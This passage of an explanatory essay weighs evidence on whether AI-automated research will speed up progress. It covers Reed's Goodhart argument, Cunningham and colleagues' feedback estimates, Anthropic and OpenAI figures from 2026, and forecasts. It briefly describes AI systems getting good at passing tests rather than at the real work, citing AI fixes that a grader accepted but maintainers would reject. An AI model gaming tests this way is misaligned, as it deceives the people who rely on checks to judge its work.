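Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even a successful explosion in AI research might not produce a superintelligence that is good at everything, though he admits the essay makes bombastic claims. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed thinks AI systems shut in a data centre would become very good at passing tests and much less good at the work the tests are meant to measure.

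Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise. They can practise programming because people have published enormous amounts of code, and a written program is the finished work. For most other jobs, the internet contains only advice and commentary. Training a model on it is like teaching a chess program from commentary without any games. He says more efficient learning would not help if nobody has recorded the relevant data.

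Reed doesn't think simulations would fill the gap, because a simulated customer can't reveal what real customers will want. Tests can mislead even in programming. He cites a finding that project maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI-written fixes that an automatic grader had accepted.

This is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but it applies more to some tasks than others. The rules of Go were enough to score AlphaGo Zero's practice, and a computer can similarly check a mathematical proof. People also start new jobs without records of anyone doing them, and learn as they go. Reed replies that AI researchers would need varied real problems to find out which method of learning on the job works best. But AI companies already have millions of users who bring them real problems, so a system that learned quickly from use could collect experience much faster than one person.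 Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but expects it to come through slow and expensive use across the economy.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar in their model by separating narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter elsewhere. Progress could speed up in the narrow abilities alone. It could also come in spurts if AI improves only some parts of the software. For example, code that runs at half a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast, however many AI systems work on it.

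### The evidence from 2026

Companies have published a lot of evidence that AI now does much of their research work, but nearly all of it is self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote all their own code, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and then let AI agents edit whole files. The table gives figures from the two leading companies, as reported by Chan et al. and Cunningham et al.

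| Measure | Change | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | From a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic, whose own models made the ratings |
| Code added per engineer per day at Anthropic | About eight times as many lines in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
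| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs its coding agents | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast AI is improving. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger because AI also helps with the rest, but new bottlenecks appear. Anthropic says human review of code now slows its work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The METR investigation at Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, a much smaller change than the 26-fold rise in automated work.

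Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They take r to be 1, so each doubling of software efficiency has to double research effort. Past data suggest that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between the release of the company's first coding agent in February 2025 and its Claude Opus 4.8 model, and a 9% gain for each point compounds to about a fourfold gain. A 15% gain for each point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers'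 time is only one part of research effort.

But an average can hide a recent change. If all the benefit had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, each recent point would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. If AI only doubled productivity, which is the upper end of METR's survey of technical workers, the same calculation gives 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising, but they don't have the data to say how quickly. Two of them write for METR that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

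Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that AI's contribution to research is still below the level that would trigger an explosion but is probably approaching it. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, do research projects that take people months, but they also note that GPT-6 Astra still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. The paper deserves attention partly because its 22 authors work at competing companies as well as at universities. They include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern neural networks. However, the paper relies on the same company figures and uncertain estimates of r.

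Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion sooner. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

The companies could narrow this disagreement by publishing more of what they know. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to give randomly chosen research teams extra staff or computing power and measure the effect on progress. This would show how far extra researchers can make up for less computing power. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they could work with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
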